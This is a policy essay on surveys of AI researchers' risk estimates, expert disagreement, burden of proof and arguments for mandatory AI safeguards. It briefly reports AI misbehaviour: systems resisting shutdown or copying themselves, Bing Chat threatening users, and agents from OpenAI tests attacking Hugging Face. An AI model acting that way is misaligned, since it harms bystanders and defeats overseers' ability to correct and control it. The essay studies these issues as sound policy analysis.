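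Field asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The table gives each group's average rating for six of the statements. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
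|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
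| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". People who hold these beliefs compare AI with other software and would like AGI sooner. The other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that AIs will develop drives of their own and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who hold these beliefs think of future AI as more like a new species. Respondents were divided especially clearly on the statement about turning AIs off. Those who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8.

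The two clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak (1 would be a perfect correlation). Academics and industry staff are also close to the midpoint on most statements.

Since 43 per cent and 77 per cent add up to more than 100, at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible because the first is about whether people exaggerate the risk, while the second is only about whether someone should pay attention to it. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, and often hears others put it at 50 per cent, could agree with both.

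Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from one fellowship. Only seven of them seem to have rated the statements, since all nine averages Field gives for the group are exact sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7). By the same reasoning, the industry averages come from 14 people. The gap between 1.57 and 3.27 is too wide to dismiss as noise, but people who join a safety fellowship have presumably already decided that the risks aren't overstated.

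Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Hinton's argument that a system may seek control and resist shutdown as a means to other goals. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

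His data don't establish this. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the statement that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People's opinions could also affect their familiarity, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and those who find the first few arguments silly stop reading. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so some evidently knew the idea without knowing the term. Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, either one of three warnings or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and he could not show that the warnings had any effect.

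### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, with 352 respondents that year, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but was conducted in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six venues and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It then removed those it had invited by mistake.

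For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher.

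The median had doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier, but the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. The wording matters too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey had four versions of the question, one of which already produced a median of 10 per cent. None of the versions separates extinction from disempowerment, so these figures don't show how many researchers expect people to die.

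The dates researchers forecast can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites this 69-year gap as evidence of a strong framing effect. In the latest round, the two dates were 2042 and 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so at least one answer in each pair must be badly wrong. The same respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction deserve similar caution.

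Critics have also questioned who answers these surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to an earlier round. She says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard", and that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. In the journal article on the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and co-authors reply that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about which groups took part, but worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to respond. The review of forecasting methods raises the opposite possibility, that surveys of AI researchers attract people who are optimistic about the field.

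Who answers a survey can greatly affect its result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, who were asked nearly the same question as in AI Impacts' survey. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. AI Impacts used a much better method, inviting everyone who had published in certain venues, but only a tenth of them responded. Portfolio notes that staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented as well, because those companies now publish less.

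In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed people who study AI risk for a living. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 269 of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, a threshold far below extinction. These specialists know the subject better than the average conference author, but people who think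 the danger is imaginary seldom make a career of studying it, so the panel probably underrepresents sceptics.

### What researchers worry about most

Fewer researchers seem to worry about existential risk when they can name their own concerns. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues think the survey is the largest of its kind yet (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Asked an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Karanam, a member of the team, asks *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* in the title of an article, and answers "Our survey suggests not".

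Tech Brew (2025) reports figures that appear to come from the same survey. Some 54 per cent of researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal and 9 per cent saw more risks. The most common concerns were misinformation (77 per cent), the use of personal data without consent (65 per cent) and cybercrime (59 per cent).

Karanam's conclusion is too strong, because people usually worry most about things that are likely or already happening. Someone can give a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still think more often about fake news. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey showed roughly this pattern. When asked about scenarios for the next 30 years, 83 per cent felt substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, and 46 per cent felt the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The order of concerns is therefore the same in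 both surveys. Campaigners choose which survey to quote depending on whether they want to show that researchers take extinction seriously or that researchers are more concerned about other problems.

### Sceptics and worried experts in the same room

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, tested whether long conversations would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together, as they should if people disagree because they haven't heard the other side. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the institute had found that specialists gave much higher odds of disaster than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. For the new study, it recruited 22 people from both sides. Everyone in the "concerned"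 group was a specialist, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters.

The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify exactly where they disagree. Participants read background material, debated people from the other group with a moderator present, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median specialist spent 31 hours on this and the median superforecaster 80.

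At the end of the study, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

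The institute found that ignorance of the other side's case explained little of the disagreement, since participants had engaged with it at length. Expectations about the next few years also explained little, and both groups thought that AI able to outperform people at nearly all paid work would probably exist by 2100. They differed mainly over what would happen after that, including how quickly such systems would gain power and whether people would notice problems in time and respond. The institute also found signs of a deeper difference in outlook. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing gradually and wanted very strong evidence for any extreme claim, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about what happens when something smarter than humans arrives.

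Some of the gap was also about timescale. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the closeness of these estimates as one of the study's most striking results. Someone who expects a catastrophe only centuries from now would sound like a sceptic in most debates about present laws.

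These findings count against Field's suggestion that more familiarity would reduce scepticism. Matthews, a journalist who covered the study, similarly argued that if a lack of information were the cause, so much information should have changed people's views more. But the institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, and people who take part in such exercises tend to have firm opinions. An ordinary machine-learning engineer with no settled view might be much easier to persuade. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the study.

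The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that forecasts AI's progress and effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 survey. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Assuming AGI arrives this century, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. The panel's experts work in a wider range of fields than the worried specialists in the 2023 study, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the newer results fit the earlier finding that people who doubt AI will cause a catastrophe can still expect it to make substantial progress.

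### Surveys that ask about regulation

The best-known survey to ask about regulation is by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In August 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. It also surveyed 1,013 AI experts that year, eWeek reports. Pew asked both groups whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough.

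In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much, although 47 per cent of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public. So enthusiasm for AI doesn't imply opposition to regulating it, and many of the experts who support regulation are not hostile to the technology.

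Polls of the public alone give more dramatic numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53 per cent is hard to interpret, because few people who seriously expected to die would behave as most Americans do. Many of them may have been expressing general unease. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites another poll, by the AI Policy Institute, in which 83 per cent of Americans favoured "regulating or slowing" AI development. The institute advocates regulation, and the figure combines two policies that many people would want to separate.

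There are few surveys of policymakers, and they are old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on two rounds, one in 2022 before ChatGPT's release and one in 2023 after it, in which a majority of local policymakers supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more strongly, but Republicans moved to majority support between the rounds. The paper identifies only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, in which Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about adopting AI for uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery. Local officials don't vote on bills like SB 53, and both surveys predate every American frontier AI law. Votes and speeches are better evidence of what state legislators and members of Congress think, though politicians vote and speak with an audience in mind.

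### Asking about danger and asking about law

Someone's view of how dangerous AI is doesn't reveal what law they want or even, AI Impacts' figures show, whether they want AI to slow down. Asked what global rate of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent of researchers chose a faster rate, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Yet 51 per cent had given at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something like it. If the two questions reached similar people, at least one researcher in six saw that much danger but did not choose a slower rate.

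Opinion may have shifted since the Hugging Face attack. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and nearly 40 per cent wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently citing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. The sample was small and the question was worded differently from the one behind AI Impacts' 34 per cent, so the comparison only suggests a shift.

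Wanting slower progress is also different from supporting a mandatory safeguard. Companies could slow down by agreement, and a company can publish a safety framework and report its incidents, as California requires, without slowing down much. Some 72 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research, which governments can fund without compelling developers to do anything. The Delphi panel expected cost-effective mitigations to cut the number of risks above the 10 per cent mark from 18 to five, but the estimate applies equally whether companies adopt the mitigations by choice or under threat of a fine.

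Pew's question comes closest to the dispute over mandatory safeguards, but it is too broad to settle it. "Regulation of AI" could mean rules on deepfakes, hiring software or personal data as easily as rules on frontier models. Someone who wants only a disclosure law but expects Congress to pass nothing would also answer "not far enough", as would someone who wants superintelligence banned. Researchers would learn more by asking separately about specific measures, such as Illinois's yearly audit or the European Commission's power to withdraw a model, and describing the penalties and likely costs of each.

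AI researchers' answers to surveys about mandatory safeguards need careful reading. Field points out that experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in making it safe, and are even less likely to be experts in law. Researchers are well placed to judge whether a test can detect a dangerous ability, but people who have audited companies or enforced laws requiring safeguards would be better judges of whether a company tests more carefully when it faces a fine.

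## Who has to prove what before a rule is made

Geoffrey Hinton and Jensen Huang agree that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. How a lawmaker should respond depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who has to supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. The missing probability counts against developers if they have to show that their models are safe, and against the government's rule if the government has to show that the models are dangerous. Two legislators who agree on every fact about AI could therefore vote differently because they place the burden of proof on different sides.

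The law places the burden of proof differently for different products. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A furniture maker can sell a new chair without approval, and an official who wants it off the market has to show that it is dangerous. The law can also vary how strong the proof must be. When a whistleblower sues a company under SB 53, the company has to meet a stricter standard than the whistleblower does. People who call for evidence before AI regulation seldom say how much they want or for which rule.

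### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir defend the precautionary principle in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*. They define it as considering potential future harms and acting before anyone is fully certain of them. They complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain portray this approach as Luddism.

Rosner and Bakir's definition of the precautionary principle allows a government to act without proof, but it doesn't require developers to prove anything. Critics usually attack a stricter version, which does. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer objects that precaution treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". Nobody can prove that a new technology will never do harm, so the strict version, taken literally, would permit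 almost nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made the related objection that regulation has risks too. If a rule might delay an AI system that would have found a new drug, strict precaution forbids the rule as well as the system. Neither objection has much force against Rosner and Bakir's version. Thierer also complains that the principle gives no guidance on when to act or how to weigh what precaution gives up, and this applies to both versions.

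The opposite default is "permissionless innovation", which Thierer defined in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk published on the blog Technology Liberation Front. Under this principle, people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and society can deal with any problems later. Thierer acknowledges that this puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop a technology. He argues that innovation does more than anything else for long-term human well-being, that societies learn by trial and error, and that policy should respond to concrete potential harm instead of worst-case hypotheticals. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that, under his position on AI, the government would still enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself.

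The usual objection is that trial and error works only if society can recover from the errors. Thierer's definition allows for this, because someone could make a compelling case in advance. But he wants evidence of concrete harm, and there is little of that for a danger that has never occurred. He also concedes that people don't agree on what counts as technological harm. They could therefore disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face is the compelling case or a computer crime that existing law covers.

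An article in Communications of the ACM presents these two principles as the general options for AI policy: set limits or bans in advance, or let innovation proceed and intervene afterwards. A duty to report incidents fits neither description, since it applies in advance but doesn't stop anyone from building anything. Much of the disagreement about precaution is about bans, and milder rules leave more room for agreement.

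### The evidence dilemma

Both defaults work best when good evidence arrives early. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains why it often doesn't, and calls the result an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may happen before it arrives.

The training thresholds in the Californian and European laws illustrate the danger of acting early. They cover only the computing power used to train a model, but developers have found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A law could therefore miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one.

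Waiting for more evidence is risky because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Some harms appear only when people use a model. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Developers also hold much of the existing evidence, including safety problems they found in training and the behaviour of in-house systems more capable than any the public can use.

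The dilemma means that people who want to wait for evidence should be able to explain where it will come from. It doesn't favour either side, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy.

### Proof first, or rules that produce it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against making proof of harm a condition of regulating. It quotes several people who lean toward requiring such proof. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the SB 53 he later signed, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal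 risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive remarks than about its subtler biases. A dangerous system can also have a reassuring record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986.

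They also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks because the industry was disputing strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe is thin. The ozone layer, another of their examples, is a better comparison because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

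Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what AI developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept a lack of evidence as a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to pass a process rule, because the rule would help produce that evidence.

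Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registering frontier models with the government, assessing risks, commissioning outside assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, by their count, the United States had only one, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several. They also point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A legal duty to document risks would make it harder for companies to follow that advice.

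They underestimate the burden of these rules. They call the downside of registration practically negligible, and it probably is, but the list also includes outside risk assessments, which are much more work. Requiring a company to report whatever it finds could even encourage it to look less hard, so it should also be required to test.

Twenty researchers took a position between these two in *Science* in July 2025, as described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. Seventeen of them had argued in a 2024 article, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues criticised that article for vagueness and for not disclosing five authors' ties to industry. The 2025 paper lists its authors' commercial interests, acknowledges that tobacco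 and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and urges policymakers not to remain idle while the evidence is weak.

The 20 researchers want governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to both the public and officials. They would also protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, because companies' terms of service often forbid the necessary methods. They recommend incentives for testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require risk assessments. The two groups disagree much more about compulsion than about what information is missing.

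The *Science* paper also recommends "if-then" protocols, which specify in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. For example, legislators could require a developer to restrict access to a model if independent evaluators find that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Legislators could vote for this protocol even if they disagree about whether or when evaluators will find that.

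Rules that generate evidence draw wider support partly because they suit people who disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Those who think developers should show that their models are safe get the documents that would show it, while those who think the government should show that models are dangerous have to let it collect the information it needs to do so. Incident reports would be useful even if catastrophe turned out to be very unlikely, because they would also reveal more ordinary faults.

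Some people object that reporting duties are a first step towards stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers they were needed. This should satisfy people who would accept stricter rules given good evidence, unless they expect officials to misread it. It is also unclear how much the information will help. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States began introducing such measures too recently for anyone to know how useful they are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics and worried specialists didn't expect even the answer to one of their best questions to bring their views much closer together.

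### Whether estimates of existential risk can guide policy

Reports of incidents mostly concern today's models. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe the wrong technology. Estimates of existential risk therefore rest largely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't restrict AI on the strength of them. Their argument has these steps:

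1. A government that limits people's freedom must justify it, and not with a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, by a reliable theory or by a record of good forecasts.
3. No past cases are close enough. An insurer can predict car accidents from those of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened.
4. No theory is good enough. Physics and observations of small asteroids let scientists estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, but AI risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it.
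5. No forecaster's record shows skill at this kind of question.
6. The estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting.
7. Governments should therefore reject costly restrictions based on these estimates and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

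Narayanan and Kapoor use the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament to show how widely estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 vary. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, partly on mathematical grounds, that someone who badly exaggerates rare dangers could still have an excellent forecasting record. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly on each. The average difference between their scores is tiny compared with the effect of luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent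 sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. It would take around a trillion on the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

These numbers are so large partly because the two people in the calculation forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect both in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. If every question were about an event with a probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand would be enough. A large forecasting project could ask that many, so exaggeration is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But they are still right that someone who is good at forecasting other rare events may not be good at forecasting this one.

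Some critics reject the demand for a method. The online show Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and can apply to an event that has never happened. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, likewise argued that probabilities for unique events are useful to policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these particular estimates of AI risk to justify restrictions on people who don't share them, but they don't object in principle to giving unique events probabilities. Defending the Bayesian view therefore answers only part of their argument.

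A reader commenting under the essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, if nobody can estimate that risk. They promise a further essay on that claim. They also write that the "burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", because the people asking for restrictions are the ones relying on high estimates. This is reasonable if building AI needs no justification and restricting it does. But someone who thinks a developer must justify exposing the public to a danger would put the burden on the developer, and could use the same unreliable estimates to argue for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue well against treating a survey average as a measurement, but their argument can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, because they start by assuming an answer.

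### An illustrative calculation

Lawmakers who won't estimate a probability still have to vote, and a calculation can tell them how high it would have to be for a rule to pay. The figures here are invented. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year, the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the rule would prevent a fifth of such catastrophes. The expected benefit each year is the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, multiplied by the fraction prevented and by the loss. The rule therefore pays if

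yearly probability > cost ÷ (fraction prevented × loss)

which is $2 billion ÷ (0.2 × $1 trillion), or 1 per cent. If the rule prevents only a fiftieth of catastrophes, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

| Yearly probability without the rule | Expected benefit if it prevents a fifth | Expected benefit if it prevents a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
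| 3% | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion |

People can disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and still agree on a rule. If the rule prevents a fifth of catastrophes, someone who puts the yearly probability at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent should both support it. But two people who both say 3 per cent will vote differently if one thinks the rule prevents a fifth of catastrophes and the other thinks it prevents a fiftieth. They need evidence about how well the rule works, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice.

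Cheap rules need much less proof to justify them. A reporting duty that cost $20 million a year and prevented one in 50 catastrophes would be worth its cost if the yearly probability of a catastrophe were above 0.1 per cent.

The calculation needs a yearly probability, and it is easy to put in one for the whole century by mistake. A steady 1 per cent a year adds up to slightly more than an even chance of catastrophe by 2100. Someone who expects a 10 per cent chance by 2100 is giving about 0.14 per cent a year. That is too low to justify the $2 billion rule, even if it prevents a fifth of catastrophes, unless a catastrophe would cost more than about $7 trillion. Extinction would be worse than that, but it has no sensible price. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that treating the loss as practically infinite leads to a version of Pascal's wager, in which even the tiniest probability justifies any measure.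 The same reasoning would equally justify rejecting regulation if there were a tiny chance that regulation caused extinction.

The probability "without the rule" is hard to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who assumes AI will keep getting more powerful with no further work on control is estimating the risk of a scenario that won't happen. If credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the calculation can't settle whether to make the rule, and the decision again depends on who bears the burden of proof.

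The calculation leaves out whether society can recover. It treats a $1 trillion loss that takes ten years to repair the same as a permanent loss of $1 trillion, though the permanent loss also takes away the chance to learn from the mistake. Some decisions about AI are irreversible. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. People who are especially averse to permanent loss would support a rule even if the probability of loss were below the threshold.

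It also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the yearly probability is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, and a year of research would reveal which. The average is 1 per cent, so a rule that prevents a fifth of catastrophes breaks even. If lawmakers could never repeal the rule, they should wait, because they would impose its costs only if the danger were real. If they could repeal it easily, they would do equally well by passing it now and dropping it if the danger proved imaginary. And if only the rule itself would produce the evidence, as a reporting duty might, they would learn nothing by waiting. Sceptics therefore have a good reason to ask for expiry dates. Waiting may also hurt the industry. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* explains that companies, especially small ones, tend to postpone investment when they can't predict the rules.

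Finally, adding up costs and benefits leaves out who pays and who is harmed. Developers and their customers would pay most of the $2 billion, while much of the $1 trillion would fall on people who had no part in building the model and may never have used it. A developer doing the same calculation for itself would count only the part of the loss it expected to pay.

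## The argument that companies will not take enough care without a law

The main argument for binding safeguards starts from the gap between the losses a developer could cause and the losses it expects to pay for:

1. A failure of a frontier model could seriously harm people outside the company that built it.
2. The company would bear only part of that loss.
3. If one company slows down to take more care, its rivals gain.
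4. A company can withdraw a promise to take care when keeping it becomes expensive.
5. A law can change these incentives by making carelessness cost a company more than care.
6. Without a law, therefore, companies will take too little care.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this case, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that a developer may be unable to prevent misuse once people have access, and that the abilities can spread quickly to others. It called self-regulation an important first step but said governments would have to ensure that companies met common standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked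 computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and the real attack did little economic damage. But Hugging Face had no part in the OpenAI tests that led to the attack, so the incident shows that one company's failure can hurt another.

In a 2023 draft of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues compared AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs and leave society to deal with the consequences. To take an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 to 1 per cent. On average it saves society $100 million, so it is worth buying. But a company that would bear only a fifth of the loss saves $20 million, so it won't buy it. This part of the argument doesn't depend on a race, because a company with no rivals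 would make the same choice, and rivals that trusted one another completely might agree to skip the safeguard together.

Competition also discourages companies from delaying a release. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay is expensive. The article is about delays caused by the government, but a company that delays by choice loses the same income and gives its rivals time to catch up. Pausing is harder still for a company with large fixed bills. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

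Promises don't remove these pressures. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that American developers submit their models for government testing voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. Wheeler (2026) explains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord of September 2026 lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

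OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. The argument that a law would help is mostly about money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulations change what is profitable.

Some people who support binding rules are concerned less with companies' incentives than with who decides how much risk society accepts. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wants AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he asks whether the people who hold power over AI will write its rules, or institutions that answer to the public. Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits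 of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). He may well be right, since no useful technology is perfectly safe. But in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos objects to letting companies that profit from a product decide how much risk society should accept, an objection that would apply even if every company were very careful.

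### Two companies and one safeguard

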